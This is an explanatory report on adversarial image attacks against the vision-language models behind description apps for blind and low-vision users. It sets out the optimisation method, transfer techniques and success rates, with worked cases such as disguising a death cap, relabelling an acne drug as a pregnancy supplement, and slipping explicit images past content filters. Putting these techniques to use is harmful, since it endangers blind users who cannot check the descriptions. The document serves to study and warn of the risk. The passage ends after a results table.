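# Adversarial image risks for blind and low-vision users of AI image description

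## What do AI description services do, and how do blind people use them?

An AI description service is an app or device feature that describes an image in speech or text, or answers questions about it. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, meaning here people who cannot see an image well enough to check a description of it, use these services to read their post, tell tins apart and find out what is in a photograph. The software behind a service is usually a vision-language model, a program that takes an image and text and produces text. Security researchers have found that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such models confidently describe something else. Blind users cannot catch the mismatch by looking at the picture, as sighted users can. Other researchers have studied how blind people cope with the ordinary mistakes of these services. No published experiment appears to have given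 deliberately altered images to blind users, so any estimate of the danger to them rests partly on inference.

### The services

Be My Eyes, the best-known volunteer service, is an app that connects blind callers with sighted strangers over video. In April it had one million users and ten million volunteers, by the company's count (Be My Eyes, 2026). Its AI feature, Be My AI, describes a photo and then takes follow-up questions, and a user can call a volunteer from inside the chat at any point. The company's help page *Be My AI Image to text assistance* says the feature runs on "the GPT language model from OpenAI" but gives no version. *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (Be My Eyes, 2023) named GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded several times. The company's *Using Be My AI* tells people not to scan medicine bottles or read dosages with the feature, and to take sensitive personal or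 financial papers to a trusted friend or relative.

Aira, a Californian company, has for more than a decade connected blind customers with trained human agents who look through the customer's phone camera. Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reports that Aira has worked with Google DeepMind and now has models that can do some of this work, though it does not name them. Aira is keeping its few hundred human agents. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, gave counting the steps left in a staircase as an example of a task still too hard for AI. *I Can See Forever!* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar complaint from visually impaired volunteers who tried live video models, including the now dated GPT-4o. They liked the speed but distrusted the models on stairs. Aira's agents also use AI themselves when a caller's question is unfamiliar,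 so a customer who calls a person may still get an answer that relies on a model.

Microsoft's Seeing AI is a free app that started as a research project in 2017. Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* lists its "channels", which are separate modes for short text, documents, product barcodes, banknotes, people and scenes. The scene channel gives a one-line summary, and users can tap "more info" for a much fuller description. They can also ask questions about a scanned document, such as the price of an item on a receipt. Microsoft doesn't name the app's AI model or mention human helpers in the announcement.

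Phones and computers increasingly have the same ability built into their screen readers, the programs that speak whatever is on a display. In May, Apple (2026) previewed a version of its screen reader VoiceOver, due later in the year, that describes photographs, scanned bills and other images anywhere on the device. A companion feature, Live Recognition, answers questions about the camera's view. Apple credits both to Apple Intelligence, its brand name for AI features, without naming a model. In the forum thread *What's new with voiceover on iOS 27* (2026), a commenter who had not installed the beta, but was relying on another person's post about it, said the image descriptions do not work without an internet connection. If that is right, servers probably do at least part of the job. On Windows, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions*, last updated in June 2025,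 limits the fuller descriptions in the Narrator screen reader to certain newer PCs; other machines rely solely on online services. Neither company mentions a way to call a sighted person from these features. Apple warns against using its features in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for medical diagnosis or treatment, and Microsoft warns against using its descriptions for medical images or for images in legal or financial documents where accuracy is critical.

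With smart glasses and live camera modes, users don't have to take a photo. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are "Changing the Game" for Disabled People* (2026) describes a button that wearers can set to trigger a prompt such as "describe what's around me", or to connect them to a Be My Eyes volunteer. Since March, wearers can also start a hands-free video call to a friend, a relative or the support desk of a company such as Amtrak or Hilton (Be My Eyes, 2026). Be My AI does not run on wearables, so the descriptions on these glasses come from Meta's own assistant, and Be My Eyes is used only for calls to people. Envision sells glasses that narrate surroundings, read documents and identify specific faces, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*. Google has a comparable feature for Android phones that describes the camera view for blind and low-vision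 users, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026).

### What people use them for

The best figures on use come from a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 79% of BLV respondents used AI descriptions. The survey covered 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them with disabilities, and nineteen disability organisations helped to shape the questions. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed the responses in *Innovation for Access*. When asked whether they had used AI to turn pictures into text, 705 people answered yes or were not sure. The researchers dropped 10 who skipped the later questions and 73 whose later answers showed that they did not use such tools. Of the remaining 622 users, 290 were BLV, 168 were sighted with another disability and 164 had no disability.

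| Use of AI visual description | BLV users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 93% | 60% |
| Describing photos | 78% | 42% |
| Describing scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Identifying object details, such as what is in a can | 76% | no figure |
| Describing videos | 39% | 40% |
| Use at least once a day | 51% | 9% |

Half of the BLV users rely on AI description every day, while for most sighted users it is an occasional convenience. BLV respondents also described using it for things that providers warn against, including reading a tax form and the directions on a medicine, and about one in five reported a mistake that had hurt them. These figures are self-reported and predate the features that Apple and Google released in 2026, so daily use may well be higher now.

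Privacy affects whether people choose an AI or a human to read for them. In Hanuschock and Silverman's study, 60% of all users said they would rather have an AI than a human read sensitive documents, provided the tool neither saved nor shared the image. Only 17% of disabled users still preferred the AI if the tool would share the image with a technology company. Be My AI sends every photo to OpenAI. A blind person with a private letter therefore has a reason to avoid both AI and human readers, and some will choose the AI so that no acquaintance sees the page.

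The survey figures combine two kinds of picture that pose quite different problems. One is a photo that the user takes of a physical thing, such as a can, a letter or a street. The other is an image file that someone else made, such as a picture in a social media post, an email attachment or a shop's product photo. Nearly every service accepts both. On a phone, a user can press and hold a public picture online to send it to Be My AI, or share one from the photo gallery. This does not always work on Facebook, and Henshaws' *Be My AI*, a guide from a British sight-loss charity, advises readers to save the picture to the phone first. On a computer, Be My Eyes can describe the whole screen, an image file, a copied image or a webcam picture. The App Store listing for Microsoft's *Seeing AI* covers images shared from mail and other apps, videos and PDF documents.

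The important distinction is who controlled the pixels, the coloured dots that make up a digital picture. Someone who makes an image file can set every dot exactly and then send the file on. A manufacturer or vandal who prints something on a can has less control, because the user's camera makes the picture, and distance, angle, light and focus all affect the result. An old holiday snapshot that a user uploads from her own gallery therefore belongs with the camera photos, even though it arrives as a file. A screenshot is a mixed case, because the user's device captures it but it may contain a stranger's picture almost dot for dot.

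The survey does not separate the two. Its question about photos covered those "taken by oneself or others", and reading text could mean reading a paper letter or a picture of one. The answers about scenes and objects suggest mostly camera use. The 78% who have photos described is therefore an upper limit, in this sample, on the share who use AI on other people's photographs, and no figure exists for how often they do so.

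### From picture to speech

Suppose a woman photographs a tin from her kitchen cupboard with Be My AI. Her phone turns on the flash if the room is dark. The camera stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. If she shared a picture from a website, the numbers would come from the website instead of her camera.

Phone photos often contain twelve million pixels or more, which is more than vision-language models usually take in, so software shrinks the picture before the model receives it and commonly compresses it as well. JPEG, the most common photo format, saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Be My Eyes does not state in its guide which sizes or settings it applies, or whether its own software or OpenAI's shrinks the picture. Resizing and compression both change pixel values, so an attacker who hides something in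 those values needs it to survive these changes.

Be My Eyes then passes the picture to OpenAI, where the model turns it into words. In published designs, the pixels first go through a vision encoder, which converts them into numbers. A typical encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. The encoder is trained to give similar contents similar lists, so the lists for two brands of tinned tomatoes are closer to each other than to the list for a tin of dog food. In the usual design for video models, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a "projection layer" then maps the encoder's output into the form in which a language model represents text. OpenAI has not published the internal design of its current GPT models, so this is only a likely outline of how Be My AI works.

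The language model writes the answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes which continuations are likely, given the embeddings, the user's question and the text so far. It has no access to the tin itself. If the embeddings of her tomatoes were close to those of dog food, the model would write a fluent, specific description of dog food.

Finally, the description is read aloud. Be My AI waits until its answer is complete so that a screen reader, such as VoiceOver on an iPhone or TalkBack on an Android phone, receives it in one piece. People without a screen reader hear the app's own voice. Synthetic speech sounds the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so listeners hear doubt only if the wording expresses it. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead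 of the specific visual information they needed. A listener who wants one fact has to pick it out of the long answer, and can easily fail to notice that a detail in the middle is wrong.

### Hallucinations and chosen errors

Vision-language models produce false details, which researchers call hallucinations, even when nobody has tampered with the picture. One respondent quoted by Hanuschock and Silverman photographed a tube of topical medicine and asked for the directions. The answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user caught the mistake at once because the tube held no tablets, and decided to confirm such things with a human from then on.

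An attacker can also cause errors deliberately. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts with a source image, which is what a sighted person will see, and picks a target, the image or text whose content the model should report instead. The attacker then computes a perturbation, a small change to the pixel values that pushes the model's answer towards the target. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, and the result looks much more like a hallucination.

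A hallucinated description and one caused by an attack can sound identical when read aloud. But hallucinations are accidental and often conflict with something the user already knows, as the tablets did. An attacker can choose a plausible falsehood, such as a different dose for the same cream or a different account number on the same bill, so the user's common sense is much weaker protection. The attacker can also choose which picture to alter and when to use it, and everyone who opens the altered file gets the same pixels.

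An attacker can compute a perturbation most easily with a copy of the model, but the public has no copy of the OpenAI model behind Be My AI. Attackers therefore often compute the perturbation on a model they can inspect and rely on transfer, meaning that the altered image also works on one they can't inspect.

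## How can a nearly invisible change make a model describe something that is not there?

A vision-language model writes its description from embeddings of the picture, so an attacker can change the description by altering only the picture. The attacker has to find pixel values that give the picture the embedding of a different scene but still let a sighted person recognise the source image.

### The search for the right pixels

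Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem: they define a score, set a limit, and let a program search for the picture with the highest score. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, use a standard version of it:

> Choose x to maximise Σ sim(f(x), f(t)), summed over the encoders f, with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

In this formula, s is the source image, t is the target, x is the altered picture the program searches for, and f(x) is the embedding that an encoder f computes for x. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The Σ means the program adds up the similarities for several encoders.

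The second half of the formula keeps the picture looking like the source by limiting how much any colour value may change. Papers usually write this limit, called the perturbation budget or ε, as a fraction of 255, the highest colour value. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the picture may change by as much at the same time.

The encoders in the formula are public, so the attacker can download them. Many attacks use several versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures. CLIP gives similar embeddings to a photo of a dog and the words "a dog", so the target can be either a phrase or a picture.

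There are too many combinations of pixel values to try them all, but because an encoder is a long chain of arithmetic, a program can calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value slightly would increase the score, and by how much. Each result is a slope, and together the slopes form the gradient. In projected gradient descent, the method that Zhang and colleagues use, the program shifts all the values slightly in the direction that increases the score. If a value has moved further from the source than the budget allows, the program sets it back to the edge of the permitted range, which is the "projection" in the name. Then it calculates new slopes and repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds per picture, though most of the gain came in the first 10,000. They chose this method, which is about a decade old, to find out how much an attacker could do with existing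 techniques.

### Why small changes add up

Changes too small to notice can turn one description into another because a picture has a great many pixel values, and an attacker can adjust all of them so that their small effects on the model's output add up.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for encoders, has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. A very simple model might multiply each value by a weight, add up the results, and report an edible mushroom if the total is high enough. If every weight has a size of 0.00001, with some positive and some negative, changing one value by 8 moves the total by only 0.00008. But an attacker who knows the signs can raise every value with a positive weight by 8 and lower every value with a negative weight by 8. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 150,528 × 8 × 0.00001, or about 12.

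If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so the total moves by roughly 388 × 8 × 0.00001, or 0.03. The computed perturbation changes each value by the same amount but moves the total almost 400 times as far. This is why the random grain of a cheap camera seldom changes what a model reports, while a computed perturbation of the same strength can.

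Over a small step, a real encoder behaves roughly like a single weighted sum. Its slopes change as the picture changes, so the program recalculates them in every round.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on where the attacker wants the embedding to go. An untargeted attack can move it in almost any direction away from the source, while a targeted attack has to bring it close to one particular embedding. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured the difference on four small open models, working directly on each model's own vision encoder. They paired 1,000 photographs at random with other photographs, so a dog in a meadow might be paired with a bedside lamp. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, Phi-3.5-Vision described the target in 2% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL in 9%, FastVLM in 26% and Granite-Vision in 41%. When any wrong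 description counted as a success, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four. In one targeted example, Granite-Vision described a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

The targeted figures are probably lower than a determined attacker would get, because Zini and colleagues ran only 50 rounds per picture, and random pairs are harder than pairs chosen because they look alike. Even so, making a model give a wrong description is much easier than making it give a particular one, and tests on commercial models show the same gap.

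### Why the same picture fools models the attacker cannot inspect

The encoder inside a commercial model is usually secret, so the attacker has to assume that it resembles the public ones. Different companies train their encoders on similar pictures to distinguish the same things, and Zhang and colleagues argue that their perturbations exploit what the encoders have in common. In one experiment, they started from random pixels and searched for a picture whose embedding matched the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result showed a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words. When they gave it to Grok 4.2, a model from Musk's company xAI, and asked for a new image based on it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking.

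This is a single example, but it suggests that a perturbation contains something like a faint sketch of the target. That would help explain why encoders the attacker has never examined also respond to it. Google's reverse image search was also affected, returning results about Musk for a photograph of Donald Trump that the researchers had altered to match Musk.

A perturbation can also fit the public encoders too closely and then fail on other models. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a program called SPARK to produce perturbations directly. A version with four times as many adjustable numbers fit the public encoders better but fooled unseen models slightly less often, in 50.8% of attempts compared with 53.4%. Using more varied encoders reduces this problem. When the same team switched the existing PRAFAttack from three public encoders to a stronger set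 of five, its average success rate against six open models rose from 61.6% to 72.6%.

Random crops help for a related reason. In each round, the program picks a random part of the altered picture, enlarges it, and calculates the slopes from that part alone. Without crops, the search can settle on a pattern that works only when the encoder's small squares fall in one position, and such a pattern is likely to fail on a model with a different grid. With crops, the squares fall somewhere new each time, so only patterns that suggest the target from many positions and at several sizes still raise the score. Crops may also help a perturbation keep working after the picture is resized for a description service's model, though none of these studies tested a description service.

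*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Attack, an attack based on random crops. In one configuration, it succeeded in 85% of attempts against GPT-4o and 76% against Gemini 2.0, but only 17% against Claude 3.5. All three models are now out of date.

Some attacks transfer poorly between models. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a program to turn any target into a perturbation that can be added to an unrelated picture, and reported that the attack also worked on commercial models from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Shahgir and colleagues tried AnyAttack on six newer open models, it succeeded in 0.4% of attempts. This may be because AnyAttack computes the perturbation without using the source image. A claim that an attack transfers is therefore of little use without the names of the models and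 the success rate for each.

### Attacks that force an exact sentence

An attacker who matches an embedding can control the subject of a description but has little control over its wording. Other attacks target the wording itself. In an early example, *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong, Russell and Emmons used altered images to control what a model wrote.

*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version called VMA. Its score is the probability that the model will answer a given question with one particular sentence. To calculate the slopes, the program has to work back through the entire model, including the language part, using the probability of every word fragment in the sentence. The search is harder because each fragment's probability depends on the fragments before it. Ordinary projected gradient descent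 failed on LLaVA, one of the study's four open models. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a smoother search that keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, and VMA then produced the wanted sentence in 90% of attempts on average.

In one of their tests, they asked the models whether an object that was clearly in a photograph was there, as a blind person might well ask. Across 518 photographs, the models wrongly said no in fewer than 7% of cases when the pictures were unaltered, and in about 99% or more when the pictures were altered with a budget of only 4/255.

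These results depend on full access to the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations transfer poorly between models with different designs, and that longer sentences are harder to force. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier research, where images meant to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions transfer unreliably, but images that make it misrecognise what is shown transfer consistently. That makes sense if exact wording depends on the details of one model and recognition depends on properties that many encoders share.

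Embedding matching is therefore the more realistic threat to Be My AI, which runs on an OpenAI model that outsiders can't inspect. An app that ran an unmodified open model would face both kinds of attack, since the attacker could download and inspect the same model.

### Choosing the target

After a successful embedding match, the model still answers as accurately as it can, but it describes the target instead of what the image shows. An attacker who wants a particular false description therefore has to find a target picture or phrase that fits the description. To pass off a poisonous mushroom as food, for instance, the attacker would use a photograph of an edible one as the target.

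Zhang and colleagues plan each attack by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model receives, who shows people one picture and the model another. The model then answers accurately about the picture it receives. If even that answer would not contain the falsehood the attacker wants, no perturbation of this kind will produce it.

For example, an attacker might want to spread a false rumour that Elon Musk has died. No target picture will make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when asked "who died today?" But the attacker can take an image of a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, alter it so that the model processes it as a photo of Musk, and ask "who is it?" The model answers "Elon Musk", which is correct for the photo but false for anyone reading the headline.

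That trick only works if the attacker writes the question. In a description service, the user asks the question or the app requests a general description, and the attacker controls only the picture. The altered picture therefore has to make the model state the falsehood in response to whatever prompt it is likely to receive. This is easy enough when the lie is about what is in the scene, because "describe this image" already asks for that. It is much harder when the lie is about something no picture shows, such as whether a shop is honest.

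The model may also describe more of the target than the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of worn-out, brandless shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, and Grok's answer mentioned Air Jordans. A sighted reader could become suspicious by comparing that answer with the shoes on the screen, which a blind listener could not do.

### Tests on photographs, people and natural objects

Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich published their study in May 2026. They tested six models that companies had already released to customers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 4.2 and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Plus. For some experiments they used a related version, such as ChatGPT or Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. They computed every perturbation on public CLIP encoders, chose the sources and targets by hand, and kept to a budget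 of 8/255 unless otherwise stated. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model's answer counts as a success for the attacker.

One experiment used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the arrival of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz. The researchers altered each photograph to match the embedding of the phrase "fake news". They then asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real (40 queries per model) and used another model to sort the answers. In a second experiment, they altered portraits of ten public figures to match each of the other nine people, producing 90 images, and asked the models who was in each one.

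| Model | Event called fake | Attacker's chosen person named | Real person not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not used | not used |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not used | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | does not name people | does not name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
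| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | does not name people | does not name people |

For seven of the eight historical photographs, every model gave the false answer at least once in five tries. A blind person who asked several times might therefore hear both answers, though Grok and Gemini would nearly always give the false one.

It is not entirely clear what the results for the historical photographs measure. The attacker wanted the models to call the photographs fake, and in one sense they were fake, because someone had tampered with them. In a separate test with portraits, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT could all pick out the altered one of two pictures when the researchers asked which was manipulated, and they pointed to visible noise. So some of the "fake" answers may come from noticing the noise instead of from the embedding of "fake news". The table of results also has no comparison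 figure for the untouched photographs. Noise is less of a concern for the portrait results, because noise alone would not lead a model to name the particular person the attacker picked.

The portraits show the same gap that Zini and colleagues found. The models nearly always failed to identify the real person, but they named the chosen substitute only about a quarter to half of the time. The attack succeeded more often when the two people were of the same gender, and least often, at 23%, when portraits of men were altered to match women. It is hard to say why, because there were only ten celebrities and their portraits also differed in pose, camera angle and skin tone.

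Even with a success rate of 22%, an attacker can keep trying. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can test their altered pictures in private before using them. With a description service, they could install the app and listen to its descriptions. If five altered pictures each had an independent 22% chance of working, at least one would work about 71% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would differ, but the attacker only needs to send the one that worked.

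These identity swaps matter less for services that don't name people in photographs, but such services can still get a person's appearance wrong. When the researchers showed Claude an image of an AI-generated woman beside a copy altered to match a man, it described two people of different genders. They also altered a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo to match an overweight man and asked Grok whether he or Musk was in better shape. Grok chose Musk, mentioning his "leaner physique". A similar alteration could mislead a blind user about what a stranger on a dating site looks like.

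In the most dangerous example, the researchers altered an image of a death cap, which causes most fatal mushroom poisonings worldwide, to match the edible oyster mushroom. In their scenario, one social media user posts the picture, says the mushrooms made good soup and recommends that others try them. Another user asks Grok whether this is a good idea, and Grok agrees. The researchers also altered an image of a pufferfish, whose poison can kill within hours, to match an edible rockfish. Grok recommended cooking it at home and supplied a recipe.

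These are single demonstrations on one model, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. They also involve a picture that someone else had altered and posted. If a blind forager photographed a death cap with her own phone, the picture would be unaltered, and any mistake in the description would be an ordinary hallucination. The experiment is closer to someone asking an app about a picture in a friend's post. Medicine packages are another obvious danger, but the printed name makes them harder to disguise, and Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255 to do it.

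In a further experiment, the researchers altered ten pornographic photographs to match pictures of dolls and teddy bears, which gave 100 images. Two commercial detectors of explicit content flagged all the originals with high confidence but rated the altered copies as neutral. Three image-generation models had refused to make cartoon versions of the originals, yet they accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered ones, depending on the model and the toy. The cartoons still showed the nudity. When asked whether such pictures were suitable for social media, ChatGPT said yes. A sighted person can see the problem before sharing such a picture, but a blind person who asks an app first could be wrongly told that it is suitable.

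How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the budget. In the identity experiment, a budget of 4/255 brought targeted success close to zero on every model, while 16/255 raised it well above the rates in the table. At 8/255, the change is sometimes barely noticeable and sometimes fairly easy to see, especially in large, sharp pictures. The researchers think choosing targets carefully could make it fainter. They also suspect an altered picture needs fairly strong patterns to transfer well.

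### Do newer models resist?

The companies behind GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick have all released newer models since that study. Description services may well have changed models too, so the exact percentages in the table may no longer apply to any app.

Shahgir and colleagues tested three of the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,000 pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Each model wrote short captions of the altered picture and the target in each pair, and another language model scored how similar the captions were from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as success. The strongest attack succeeded on 37% of the pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 51% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles, the rates were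 17%, 36% and 50%.

So the newer models remain vulnerable, but these figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The test paired pictures by a fixed scheme, regardless of whether they looked alike, which makes the task harder than altering one mushroom to match another. But the budget was apparently 16/255, twice the earlier default, which makes the task easier. The budget also makes a big difference here. In tests on open models, PRAFAttack's success rate fell from about 62% at 16/255 to 22.5% at 8/255. It is uncertain how often GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would fail at the smaller budget.

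*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested a more selective attack called VISTA on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only the Gemini model is newer than the versions in the May study. VISTA covers parts of the source image, asks an open model to describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts whose absence changes the description most. With 100 pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded in 93% of attempts on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying those models beforehand. When it queried each commercial model directly, about 121 times per image, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

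Their test for success was looser, requiring a caption score of 0.3 instead of 0.5. They also checked for three keywords that belonged to each target. In the version of the attack that probed GPT-5 directly, the descriptions contained or implied at least one keyword in 91% of cases, but all three in only 22%. So the attacker usually conveyed the general subject but lost some of the detail. A false description that depends on one precise detail would be harder to produce than one that misstates what the picture broadly shows.

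A low success rate for one attack is a poor guide to how a model will fare against another. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, M-Attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9% of the time, while VISTA succeeded 64% of the time. Extended thinking did little to help, and the model still gave the attacker's description in 60% of cases. Results for Claude also vary between studies. Claude was the most resistant of the three models that Li and colleagues attacked in 2025, but in Shahgir and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was the easiest of the three commercial models to fool. The models, attacks and scoring differ between these studies, so they don't show that Claude has become weaker.

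The attacks are also starting to need less computation. Once trained, SPARK produces a perturbation in four passes through a small network, without a separate search for each picture. On open models, it succeeded by itself in 53% of attempts and used roughly 150 times less computation than one of the established attacks it beat. Someone could use it to alter all the pictures on a website.

Some people might alter images this way for respectable reasons. Shahgir and colleagues suggest perturbations as a way to stop AI programs from scraping websites, recognising faces or solving the picture puzzles meant to keep bots out. A description service receives the same altered pixels as a scraper, so a blind visitor to a site that uses them could get a false description even though nobody set out to deceive blind people.

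## Can an altered image put false text or a false product label into a description?

Most of the false descriptions so far concerned people, scenes and natural objects. But blind people use AI description mainly to read text, and misreading one word on a medicine box or a bill can matter more than misdescribing a photograph. An altered image could lead to a false reading in three ways. The model might mistake one product for another, such as an acne drug for a vitamin supplement. It might misread the print, such as reading an appointment date of 19 May as 21 May. Or it might recite words chosen by the attacker that appear nowhere on the page.

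Researchers have made commercial models mistake one product for another, even when the product's name was printed on the box. The clearest successes at making a model misread text in a chosen way or recite exact wording involve software that the attackers could inspect completely. Chosen words have reached commercial models by a different method, in which the picture contained the words by the time the model received it.

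### Medicine boxes and watches

Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so pregnant women must not take it. In their May 2026 study of commercial models, Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of Roaccutane packaging to match Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. They asked ChatGPT for only the bottom line on whether they could take the product while pregnant, and it answered that the product was generally safe. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick each called it safe in all five queries. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave a warning.

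All 25 answers from the five models were dangerous, but they all concerned the same picture. The repeated queries measure how consistently each model misjudged this package, but they are little evidence of how many other packages an attacker could disguise.

They also tried the reverse, altering a picture of Tylenol to match Roaccutane. Tylenol is a common painkiller that doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy, but Grok 4.2 warned that the product could severely harm the baby. When the researchers asked an open-ended question, Grok followed the warning with a long explanation that named Roaccutane. When they asked for a single sentence, it gave the false warning without naming Roaccutane.

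The longer answer would help a blind woman who already knows that the picture shows Tylenol, because she would hear the wrong name and could become suspicious. If she asked because she didn't know which medicine it was, hearing the wrong name would only make the mistake more convincing.

Both medicine pictures needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the study's usual limit. Products with less print on them needed much smaller budgets. In one test, the researchers showed the models a $50 watch beside a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy. All the models picked the Casio until the researchers altered the image of the $50 watch to match a Rolex, and then all of them picked the $50 watch. In another test, the researchers used a budget of only 4/255 to alter an image of an Apple Watch to match a toy watch made of candy, and most of the models switched to a less expensive Samsung.

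The researchers also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. They took a screenshot of Amazon's search results for "smart watch" and replaced one product photo with a photo of a candy watch, altered to match an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others.

These tests measured which watch the model recommended, which is weaker evidence than a false name because noise could make a good watch look shoddy without making it look like a different product, such as candy. It is harder to see how noise alone could make a cheap watch look like the better purchase. A blind shopper who asks an app to compare product photos would face the same problem, because the seller supplies the photos.

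### Why printed words resist

The best evidence that text in an image protects it from attack comes from screenshots of news articles. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in an article, the attack failed on every model. They then altered whole screenshots, including the text, to match a picture of Elon Musk.

One article reported an arrest for drug dealing. When asked whom it was about, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk every time, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name anyone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick named neither Musk nor the right man. The other article was a *New York Times* report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki. Although his name was in the headline, five of the six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude, named Musk in every attempt. Only Llama 4 Maverick named Ahn.

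The attack failed, however, when the question was about the text. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the true headline, found the full article online, and reported the right name. It had been able to read the altered letters all along, but had answered "Who is this?" from the general look of the page.

Zhang and colleagues think text-heavy pictures are harder to attack because the models read text well. The contrast of print probably helps too. Black ink has colour values near 0 and white paper near 255. Even at 32/255, an attacker can lighten the ink only to about 32 and darken the paper only to about 223, which leaves three quarters of the contrast.

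The attack's method may also matter, because it moves CLIP's single embedding of the whole picture towards the target, while a vision-language model usually receives an embedding for each small square. The embeddings of squares that contain print may still encode the shapes of the letters. This is conjecture, but it would explain why a model can be wrong about the gist of a page and still read the text correctly when asked.

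Zhang and colleagues report that even at the larger attack budget, answers about the packages often included the original printed text. This suggests that a blind user who asks for the name on a medicine box is more likely to get a true answer than one who asks whether she can take the medicine. How much more likely is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't give a rate for how often the original text appeared, and their published medicine tests asked about safety.

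### Making a model recite chosen words

An attacker with a full copy of a model can control the model's answer, as Wang and colleagues did on open models with VMA. But the attacker also has to know the question in advance, and blind users choose their own questions.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tested a version that does not depend on the user's wording. They chose seven phrases, including a web address, a fake customer-support email address, a request for a card number and a claim that an election was rigged. For each phrase, they computed pictures meant to trigger it in response to any of 60 ordinary questions, such as "Describe this image". Those pictures looked obviously artificial, so they converted them into fainter noise with AnyAttack, the program described earlier that turns a target into a perturbation. They added the noise, with a budget of 16/255, to seven ordinary pictures: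 a dog, a cat, a collage of pop stars, a scanned bill, a web page, some program code and a chat.

They then asked small open models 15 of the questions and compared the answers for the clean and altered pictures, 6,615 pairs in all. One score measured how far the answer had changed, and a separate score measured whether it contained anything from the attacker's phrase. Many earlier studies combined these into a single success rate, which can make an attack that only confuses a model look like one that controls it.

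| Model | Wording changed | Meaning changed substantially | Any trace of the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.8% |

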